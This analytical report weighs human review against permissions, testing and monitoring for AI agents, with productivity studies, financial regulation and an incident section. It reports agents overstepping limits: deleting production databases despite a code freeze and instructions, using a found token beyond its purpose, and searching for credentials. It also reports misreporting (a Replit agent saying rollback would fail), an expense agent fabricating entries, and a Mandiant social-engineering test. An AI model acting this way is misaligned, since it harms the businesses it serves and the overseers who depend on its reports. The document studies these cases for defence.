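*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, estimated how much time an expert saves by reviewing every AI draft in office work beyond programming. It tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks in the main comparison, and 109 minutes to review a model's version.

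In their simplest workflow, the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task from scratch if the draft is not good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's time without AI and *w* the share of good drafts, the average time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Patwardhan and colleagues counted a draft as good if graders preferred it to an expert's own work. GPT-5 produced a good draft 39 percent of the time and took about 4.5 minutes per draft. The expert takes 109 minutes to review a draft and 404 minutes to do the task if the draft isn't good enough. The average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the work is 1.39 times as fast. The savings in money are somewhat larger, at factors of 1.18 and 1.63 respectively.

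| Drafts good enough | Speed with one draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.87× | GPT-4o, published |
| 39% | 1.12× | GPT-5, published |
| 75% | 1.9× | Assumed better model |
| 90% | 2.6× | Assumed better model |
| 100% | 3.6× | Upper limit that Lijo calculates |

The assumed rows use GPT-5's drafting time. This workflow saves time only if the model produces a good draft more than 28 percent of the time (113.5/404). Above that rate, review soon becomes the main constraint. With a model that succeeds 75 percent of the time, cutting review to 30 minutes would make the work 3 times as fast as doing it without the model. The company would gain less by switching to a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time, provided the shorter review caught bad drafts just as well.

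The 1.12 figure is probably too low even for GPT-5, because many drafts that lost to the expert's work were still usable. Other experts rated only about 29 percent of the losing drafts as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, the work would be about 2.2 times as fast. The review time is also uncertain, since it comes from graders comparing two or more versions of the same work.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad draft, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts were catastrophic, which is at most 1.8 percent of all drafts. At $86 per review, finding one catastrophic draft would cost about $4,700 or more, even if reviewers missed none. That would be worth paying to catch a wrong diagnosis, but perhaps not to catch an insulting e-mail.

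In a later conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 is still the newest model in this calculation. Current models are much stronger, so the published speeds are best treated as historical, but the formula still applies.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows programmers at one company through April 2026, when newer models were in use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

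The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used developers whose AI use had not changed to account for wider trends. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the earlier level as use accumulated. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The company is also a favourable case because it gave them unlimited access to AI tools.

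Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging.

This is some of the best field evidence that a company can reduce human review without a visible rise in errors. Automated review expanded at the same time, however, so the evidence doesn't show that checking is unnecessary. The reversal rate stayed constant while the number of changes doubled, so total reversals also about doubled. Reversals include only the errors that someone found, and faults in the latest code may not have surfaced before the study ended.

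Broader data are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. Bugs per developer would rise if each developer simply wrote more code, but incidents per pull request already account for the extra volume. These findings may differ from those of He and colleagues because the company in that study had better automated checks, or because Faros measures faults that rarely lead to a reversal.

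A randomised trial by the research organisation METR in early 2025 found that 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI. In Lijo's re-analysis, they also spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. *Vibe Coding* describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged in METR's follow-up, but Lijo calculates that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI. Only nine developers returned, and METR warns that selection affected the follow-up, so the results can't establish how much newer models help.

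### The claim of 25 percent more pull requests

Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic check "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). Fewer interruptions could well have this effect. But in the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared these customers with other users or with the same users before they switched, and it gives no figures on quality.

If the comparison is between different users, those who switched may already have been more productive. He et al. found that early adopters of AI tools produced nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues before adopting them. People who run several agents at once also have the most reason to turn off approval prompts, and they would produce more code with the prompts on or off.

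Comparing the same people over time would have a different weakness. Someone with a lot to build in a given month may both switch to the automatic check and submit more changes. A new model might also be released that month. And a higher count does not always mean more work, since developers can split one change into several.

Even if the whole 25 percent increase is real, someone has to review the additional changes. The same number of reviewers would have a fifth less time for each change. If they started with 8.9 minutes per change, 5 percent of changes contained an error and finding an error took five minutes on average, as in Lijo's example, their catch rate would fall from 83 to 76 percent. The number of errors that escape would rise by about 80 percent, while output would rise by 25 percent.

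### AI in accounting firms

Field evidence from accounting is closer to the work of an invoice agent. Choi and Xie (*Human + AI in Accounting*, 2025) worked with a company that sells AI accounting software to study 79 small and mid-sized firms, and surveyed 277 accountants. The software classified transactions, and accountants could accept or change its suggestions. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, firms that used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, and their accountants moved about 8.5 percent of their time from data entry to tasks such as quality assurance and talking to clients.

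Finishing monthly statements earlier could also help firms detect errors sooner. The firms with AI finished roughly two weeks after month-end, and the others took over a week longer. If staff find errors while closing the books, they would catch one made in the middle of the month after about 29 days instead of 37.

It is less clear whether the books became more accurate. The study's main sign of better quality was that the accounts were 12 percent more detailed. An accountant who files a meal under "bonuses" instead of the broader category of payroll has added detail but still made an error. Faster and more detailed accounts are useful, but neither speed nor detail measures how many errors the reviewer missed.

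*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives early evidence on how accountants review AI suggestions that come with confidence scores. Senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Junior staff more often accepted suggestions that the software had marked as uncertain, and they gained less from using it. A company that escalates doubtful invoices to its least experienced clerk may therefore gain little by doing so.

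Firms chose whether to use the software, so better-run firms may have both adopted it and closed their books faster. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem and have registered plans for a randomised experiment. The survey is also narrow, because almost all the accountants used the partner company's software or worked for the company, as the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out.

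### Missing error rates in finance and insurance

A company needs both the straight-through rate and the error rate for the same work to judge whether it can safely review only some of that work. Published accounts from finance and insurance seldom give both. Bain's *Gen AI in Finance Isn’t Failing* recommends straight-through workflows with confidence thresholds but gives no error rates. It advises finance chiefs to hold vendors accountable for more touchless processing, faster closes, fewer exceptions and lower external spending. A vendor could meet the targets for touchless processing and exceptions by flagging fewer doubtful invoices, which would let more errors through.

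Figures on returns are also scarce. According to Insurer Brain, an insurance industry wiki, only three of the 30 major insurers in one AI index have disclosed how much money AI earns or saves them.

*Learning from Accountants* (2026), by an academic who works with the invoice software company PredictAP, describes the company's selective review system. PredictAP retrains its models daily on customers' corrections, so fewer invoices should need human review over time.

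This makes the quality of review more important. If a clerk changes a correct account code to a wrong one, the model may repeat the mistake on later invoices, so the academic warns against letting it learn too quickly. An error the clerk accepts is harder to deal with because it leaves no correction to learn from and could be mistaken for confirmation that the model was right.

### Full and selective review of the same invoices

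Field data are lacking, but a worked example can show which numbers matter most. It uses the 1,000 invoices from the earlier escalation example, where 29.5 are wrong on average. Under full review, a clerk checks every invoice. Under selective review, the clerk checks only the 300 with the highest risk scores, which contain 26 of the errors.

| Per month | Full review | Selective review | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
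| Errors by the agent | 29.5 | 29.5 | Assumed |
| Invoices the clerk checks | 1,000 | 300 | Score's accuracy assumed |
| Straight-through rate | 0% | 70% | Calculated |
| Clerk's time, at 5 minutes a check | 83 hours | 25 hours | Minutes assumed |
| Average wait, if each check adds one day | 1 day | 0.3 days | Delay assumed |
| Errors the clerk catches | 60% | 60% of those checked | Borrowed from the permission-policy experiment |
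| Escaped errors | 11.8 | 13.9 | Calculated |
| Cost of checks, at $4 each | $4,000 | $1,200 | Price assumed |
| Cost of escaped errors, at $200 each | $2,360 | $2,780 | Price assumed |
| Total cost | $6,360 | $3,980 | Calculated |

As in the earlier example, full review costs more than letting every invoice through unchecked ($5,900), while selective review saves $1,920. Full review stops about two more errors a month than selective review, but the extra checks cost $2,800, or roughly $1,300 for each additional error stopped. Full review would be the better choice only if each error in the low-risk invoices cost more than $1,300 or so.

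The example assumes that the clerk is equally attentive in both cases, which favours full review because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Only 3 percent of all the invoices are wrong, compared with almost 9 percent of those the score selects. If the clerk caught less than 53 percent of the errors under full review, selective review would stop more errors with less than a third of the work.

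But the score may be less accurate than the company believes. Suppose the 700 invoices that skip review contain ten errors instead of 3.5. Full review would then stop six more errors a month than selective review, at a cost of about $470 each. Selective review would still be cheaper if each error costs $200, but not if it costs $500. A random check of the invoices that skipped review would reveal the problem.

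## Incident reports: what review and monitoring caught or missed

Usage data show how often people approve an agent's actions, but seldom what happens when an agent does serious damage. Incident reports cover far fewer cases but describe them in much more detail. Reports from 2025 and 2026 link agents to deleted data at three organizations, an outage at Amazon and two failures in accounting. Anthropic has described three dangerous actions that its automatic check stopped.

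### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

That instruction was the review step, and it worked only if the agent followed it. Lemkin had no chance to reject the change, so a more careful reviewer would have made no difference. A permission limit would have prevented the deletion. The agent was doing development work but could still write to the live database. Replit later separated development from the live database. According to Fortune (2025), it also improved its rollback system, which restores earlier versions, and added a planning-only mode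 that cannot change live code.

Lemkin discovered the deletion himself, but the agent told him that a rollback would not work. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data for good. A company therefore needs to learn from its provider or a practice run whether it can restore its data, rather than rely on the agent that deleted it.

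### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its database on April 24, 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a login problem. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

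The agent did this with an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage. The volume held both the live database and backups, and a single command deleted them all in nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, too late to stop the deletion. The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

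Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer got all its data back and that Railway keeps separate backups for disasters. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the choice clear. In either case, PocketOS had given its agent far more access than it realised.

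The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands. When Crane asked why it had broken them, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its actions is weak evidence of their cause, but this one fits the command, which identified the volume only by a code.

A reviewer would have seen the same code, with nothing to show that the volume held live data. A careful reviewer might have asked why a login problem required a deletion, but one who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved the deletion, much as Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. For review to be reliable here, the approval prompt would have had to name the live database.

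A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the loss without needing anyone's attention. Railway instead changed how deletions by direct command work. These used to take effect at once, but now they can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already could. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been fast enough. In the late-detection formula, the change reduces the share of the loss that a customer can't recover and leaves the detection delay the same.

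The 48 hours may not cover a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday.

The recovery also depended on how the agent deleted the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer had accidentally wiped a live database with a SQL command and asked for the same help. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the storage volume, and Railway keeps snapshots for volume deletions.

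### A disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one region in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times story, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

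Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected its cloud business, as the newspaper had claimed. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

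The two sides disagree more about blame than about which control failed. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which relays the Financial Times story, explains that significant changes normally need approval from several people. Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, so the deletion did not trigger the approval step and never reached Amazon's reviewers.

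Correct permissions would have sent the change to these reviewers, who would still have had to reject it. They probably would have, since deleting a whole live environment is one large and unusual decision. It is more like the agent plans that Claude Code users often reject than the routine commands they nearly always approve. Faster detection could at best have shortened the outage, and perhaps not by much if most of the 13 hours went into rebuilding.

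Amazon called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to Gizmodo, but it could have been both. The permissions made the deletion possible, and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose it. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less drastic repair. Giving an employee access relies partly on that employee's judgement, which a company doesn't get when it gives the employee's login to an agent.

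Amazon responded partly by making peer review mandatory for production access, whereas Replit and Railway changed what their software allows. TechTarget reports that Amazon's internal users of Kiro had not always had colleagues review the tool's code before then.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 also blamed people for a loss that others attributed to an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. In the case, which became public in October 2026, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. TV4 investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI.

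Regardless of who deleted the season, the backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the whole season again. Either a working backup or an account that could add files but not delete finished episodes would have prevented the loss. A trial restore could have revealed that the backup did not work. Noticing the deletion sooner would have given the producers only a few more days before the planned broadcast.

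### Two failures in accounting

The next case is closer to the invoice agent. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, is the original source, and Churchill (2026) relays the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial company, unnamed in both sources, used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and change its billing databases directly.

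One record contained a corrupted empty value, and the agent's formatting tool failed on it. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. In less than an hour, it made over 15,000 paid requests to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

Approving each request would not have been a practical defence, even with a good reviewer, because a single attempt to fix a record looks reasonable. The harm came from repeating the attempt thousands of times, so someone had to monitor the total number of attempts.

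Churchill argues that a spending alert would have come too late and that the company needed a limit that stops the agent. The figures mostly support this. The average request cost $3.33, and the agent made at least 250 a minute. The table assumes a steady rate over a full hour, so the real agent would have reached each limit sooner.

| Control | Requests before the agent stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
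| Automatic limit of 200 requests | 200 | $670 |
| Automatic limit of 2,000 requests | 2,000 | $6,700 |
| A person stops it after 10 minutes | 2,500 | $8,300 |
| No effective limit, as happened | 15,000 | $50,000 |

An attentive person with an immediate alert would therefore have saved most of the money. An automatic limit is better if the company can set it low, but a ledger agent might need 2,000 requests on a normal month-end day. A limit that high would save only about $1,600 more than the person would. However, the person would have to be available at any hour and know how to stop the agent. Knight Capital's staff did not know how to stop their trading system.

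Churchill also writes that no amount of adversarial testing would have found the fault, because nobody attacked the agent. Ordinary testing might have found it, since programmers routinely test software with empty and corrupted values, and one such record in a trial run could have exposed the loop. Of all these incidents, this is the clearest case for testing before release. Allowing the agent only to propose corrections would have protected the live transactions, but it would not have reduced the bill.

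An account published by DZone, a website for programmers, describes a much slower failure. The account does not name the company, so outsiders cannot check it. An expense agent could not read some receipts, such as faded or handwritten ones, so it made up plausible restaurants and amounts instead of passing the receipts to a person. After three weeks, an accountant doing a routine reconciliation noticed that one restaurant's address belonged to a parking garage. By then the agent had created 340 false entries worth just over $47,000.

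The company may have lost less than that, because employees had presumably paid for the meals on the unreadable receipts, but its books were wrong either way.

Faster detection would have helped more here than in any of the deletions. The agent produced about 16 false entries a day, averaging $138 each. If a clerk had compared a random 5 percent of entries with the receipts, about 20 false ones would have gone through before one appeared in the sample. The clerk would have found the problem in little more than a day, after about $2,800 in false entries instead of $47,000. A clerk who looked only at the entries would probably have found nothing, since the names and amounts seemed reasonable.

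A permission limit would not have helped, because recording expenses was the agent's job. The agent needed to escalate receipts it could not read, and the company could have tested this before release with a few faded ones. According to the account, the system had worked well in testing, so the test receipts may have been too clean.

### Three near misses at Anthropic

Anthropic has described three cases in which its automatic check blocked actions by its staff's coding agents. In one, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an attempt to upload it to an internal drive failed. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use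 a role with full control of the cloud account.

In each case, the agent then found a safer way or asked the user. The check mattered most for the report, because the company could not have undone its disclosure once strangers had read it. The company could have restarted the training jobs, though it might have lost some of the work, and could have withdrawn the excessive access if it had noticed in time.

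Permission limits could in principle have stopped all three incidents, for example by blocking uploads to public sites. But these agents work for engineers who sometimes need to publish code, stop jobs and grant access, so a fixed rule against these actions would also block legitimate work. An automatic check can take the user's request into account, which makes it more flexible but less reliable.

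Some actions did take effect. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes deleted code branches and an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster. In another logged case, which closely resembles the PocketOS incident, an agent met a login error and began searching through settings and files for other tokens without asking. Anthropic's check has a rule against this, so the check might have stopped the PocketOS agent before it found a token.

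The check might also have failed, since it missed 17 percent of real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. Anthropic published the three successes in an announcement promoting the check and did not include a similar list of recent misses.

### What each control would have changed

| Case | Could the company undo it? | Time until someone noticed | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, by rollback | Unclear | Separate development and live databases |
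| PocketOS | Yes, because Railway held other backups | Within ten minutes | Narrow token or delayed deletion |
| Amazon | Yes, after a reported 13 hours | Unclear | Correct permissions, which would have triggered approval |
| Swedish TV season | Only by editing it again | Unclear | No right to delete; working backup |
| Ledger agent | Unclear | Under an hour | Limit on requests; stop after a failed step |
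| Expense agent | Probably, by correcting the entries | Three weeks | Escalation of unreadable receipts; comparison with receipts |
| Anthropic: public report | No | Before it took effect | None; automatic check blocked it |
| Anthropic: training jobs | Partly | Before it took effect | None; automatic check blocked it |
| Anthropic: full account access | Yes, if noticed before misuse | Before it took effect | None; automatic check blocked it |

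The reports on the six completed incidents don't describe anyone looking at the harmful action and approving it. The agent either never presented the action for review or had permission to go ahead. These cases therefore add little to the experiments on careless reviewers, but they show that human review can also fail because competent reviewers never see the dangerous action.

Better permissions would have prevented the four deletions, including Amazon's, or at least sent them to a reviewer. Detection was useful where errors accumulated, as in the two accounting cases, but it had to keep up with the errors. Sampling the next day would have been soon enough for the false expenses but too late to help with the ledger agent.

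A permission limit can also be too broad to protect anything. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff attacked a company's internal coding assistant. They persuaded it that it was part of an authorised security exercise and gave it a token for their own account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company allowed connections to all of GitHub, so the assistant copied sensitive internal code there. The company should have allowed access only to its own GitHub accounts.

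### Conflicting accounts and missing cases

Public incident records can overstate a company's losses. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. Crane's account of PocketOS also predates the full recovery, so a count based on these two records would wrongly include two permanent losses.

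Companies also influence which causes appear in the record. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

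Most failures probably never become public. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on social media, but a bank has good reasons to keep quiet. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. In EY's survey, a wrong action took effect at roughly 445 organizations, which suggests that Cyera's collection contains only a fraction of the errors, though many of the errors in the survey may have been minor.

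The collection cannot provide a failure rate either, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. If the 188 cases came from 10,000 runs, agents would do damage about once in 53 runs. If they came from 100 million, the rate would be about once in 530,000, which would justify a very different level of control.

Which incidents get published also affects which controls look most useful. A deleted database stops a business and gets reported, and permission limits are well suited to preventing it. When an agent pays a real supplier $4,200 on a $2,400 invoice, the error doesn't make the news, and the company may never find out. Permission limits do little about such errors, so published incidents probably make these limits look more sufficient, and sampling and reconciliation less necessary, than they are.

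## Law and supervision: where human review can replace prior controls

A company whose agent pays suppliers can largely decide how much to test the agent and how much to leave to reviewers. It has less freedom if the agent screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, or if the company is a bank or a broker. In those cases, European law often requires human oversight as well as testing. American bank regulators have set no standard for agents, and most of the detailed advice from other financial authorities is voluntary.

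### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays invoices would normally fall outside this category. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, the company that uses the system, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

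| Duty for a high-risk system | Article | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks; test before release | 9 | Provider |
| Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Provider |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | 14 | Provider |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | 26 | Deployer |
| Monitor it in use; suspend it if a risk emerges; keep logs for at least six months | 26 | Deployer |
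| Collect and analyse data on its performance after release | 72 | Provider |

Under Article 9, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks that remain. It must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds it set in advance. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to protect against risks that persist despite the other requirements. A provider could therefore count a reviewer among its controls for a remaining risk, but having a reviewer would not excuse it from testing.

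Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Someone who watches the system and can step in may be enough, depending on the risk and on how much the system does alone. Overseers must be able to override or reverse the system's output and stop it in a safe state. Graham (2026), in *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, points out that killing a process mid-transaction would not meet this requirement. For example, if someone stopped a lending agent just after it had promised a customer a loan, the bank might have no record of the promise.

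The provider must also help overseers stay aware that they may trust the system too much. Awareness may not be enough, since the teaching experts missed many altered scores despite a similar warning.

A company that builds its own hiring agent is both provider and deployer, so it owes both sets of duties. A company that buys an agent for general office work can also become its provider if it starts using the agent to rank applicants.

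The Act comes closest to letting human work replace prior controls in Article 6. A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. An agent that puts job applications into a common format might qualify. An agent that ranks applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics would not, even if a recruiter approved every ranking, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A company can therefore avoid the duties by limiting what the agent does, but adding a reviewer is not enough.

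These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but according to Graham, the EU's Digital Omnibus regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring. Until then, a company can release an untested hiring agent without breaking Article 9, 14 or 15, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. In August 2026, standards bodies were still drafting the technical standards to help companies comply. Graham, whose employer Diagrid sells infrastructure for agents, warns that companies that now buy an agent platform without a safe stop or a way to reverse outputs will have to fix it in 2027.

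Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, a bank must report a major IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Both deadlines start only after the bank has noticed the incident, so they speed up its response to an agent's error but do not help it detect the error sooner.

Officials at the European Banking Authority want people to check AI processes at many points as well as at the end, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*. An early check can stop an error before later steps build on it, but every extra check takes up reviewers' limited attention. One official accepts a high degree of automation in identity checks and fraud detection, provided banks keep at least minimal human-on-the-loop oversight. These interview comments do not bind banks.

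### American banks

On April 17, 2026, three American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It tells banks to choose controls for such systems through their own risk management and governance.

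The exclusion covers the agent but not every model the agent uses. If a lending agent gets a credit score from a conventional statistical model, the guidance still applies to that model.

For conventional models, the guidance allows something close to releasing first and checking later. A bank generally has to validate a model, meaning assess whether it performs as expected, before first using it. A bank with an urgent business need can use the model sooner if it considers the model's limitations, informs the people concerned and chooses suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The wording implies that the bank will still finish the validation, so monitoring substitutes for testing only temporarily. A bank could sensibly take the same approach to an agent, but it could not cite the guidance as permission.

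Under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), even ignoring the guidance on conventional models will not by itself draw criticism of a bank from supervisors. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which insures deposits. But regulators can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor management of model risk. An untested agent with wide access to customers' money could plausibly count as unsafe, even if a clerk approves its payments.

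No published case shows where regulators would draw that line. By August 2026, Graham had found no enforcement action or published supervisory finding against a bank over an autonomous agent. The three regulators plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but Graham could not find the request in late August.

Other laws apply whatever technology a bank uses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires a bank that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons. A loan officer who approves an agent's refusals without knowing what they were based on cannot supply those reasons.

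Reviewing cases one at a time is also a poor way to find discrimination. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for unintended disparities from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but Graham notes that this liability remains for home loans under the Fair Housing Act. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 30 of 500 qualified applicants from one group (6 percent) and 15 of 500 from another (3 percent). Chance would seldom produce that difference, but each refusal could look like an ordinary mistake to the officer reviewing it. To find the disparity, the bank would have to compare hundreds of outcomes, in a test before release or an audit afterwards.

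The rules can also differ within one banking group. British regulators have not excluded generative AI from their model risk principles, so Graham expects that a British subsidiary may have to apply those principles to systems that the American guidance leaves out.

### American brokers

FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, addressed agents more directly in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report, which Graham quotes, lists "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks. FINRA also warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that their multi-step work can be hard to audit.

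FINRA's suggested controls include a human in the loop, restrictions on what agents can do, and logs of their prompts and outputs. A broker that relied on human approval alone would follow only part of this advice. FINRA does not prohibit agents from acting without approval, and its annual reports create no new rules.

Existing rules do apply to agents. The SEC rule that Knight Capital broke requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders above preset limits. Human monitoring does not satisfy this requirement. An SEC recordkeeping rule requires brokers to keep their business communications for three years. If an agent's messages to customers are in those records, investigators can use them to trace an error that reviewers missed.

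### Singapore's checks before each action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has proposed that software check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes the design, which MAS published in July 2026 after developing it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. The system confirms the agent's identity and authority, finds the rules that apply to it, compares the proposed action with those rules and logs the decision. It then allows the action, allows it but flags it for review, holds it until a person approves it, or refuses it.

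If the invoice company used this design, its system might allow a $900 payment to a regular supplier, and allow one of $4,200 but flag it for later review. It might hold a $12,000 payment for a manager and refuse any payment to an unverified bank account. People would review some payments before they were made and others afterwards, but the company would have to decide in advance which payments got which treatment. Like other permission limits, these rules could still let a wrong amount through.

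The design is not binding. MAS is also preparing broader AI risk guidelines, which will cover agents, and was still finalising them in August 2026. Graham reports that MAS has proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issues the guidelines.

Britain's Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance, also expects firms to match their controls to the risk of each action. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the review expects more automation of tasks that are routine or easy to reverse, and stronger controls on high-value actions. Each firm would have to decide whether people approve actions beforehand, supervise them as they happen or review only exceptions.

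### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, has dealt most directly with using human review to compensate for an AI system's weaknesses. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes how a firm can respond when a system performs poorly in tests or monitoring, such as by adding human oversight or restricting the system to lower-risk work until the concerns ease. In many cases, the FSB expects these measures to be temporary while the firm fixes the underlying problem.

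The FSB therefore accepts extra review as a stopgap for a weakness the firm has measured. A firm that has not tested its agent does not know how large the weakness is, so it cannot judge how much review would make up for it.

For agents, the draft suggests forbidding some actions, requiring approval for high-risk ones, and limiting contact with other systems until the firm is confident that the agent is safe. A firm might require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, or it could let the agent prepare payments but have a person send them.

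The draft calls it a misconception that involving a person ensures effective oversight. Reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to step in. The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. It advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve every recommendation. Planting deliberate errors among the recommendations would help show whether such reviewers are careless or the agent is accurate.

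One bank in the draft gives its reviewers a more manageable task. Its agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to detect them, and analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20 percent in a year, although the draft does not separate the agent's effect from other causes. Because the bank handles millions of payments a day, one approved rule can affect many of them, so the analysts make relatively few decisions, each important enough to justify careful reading.

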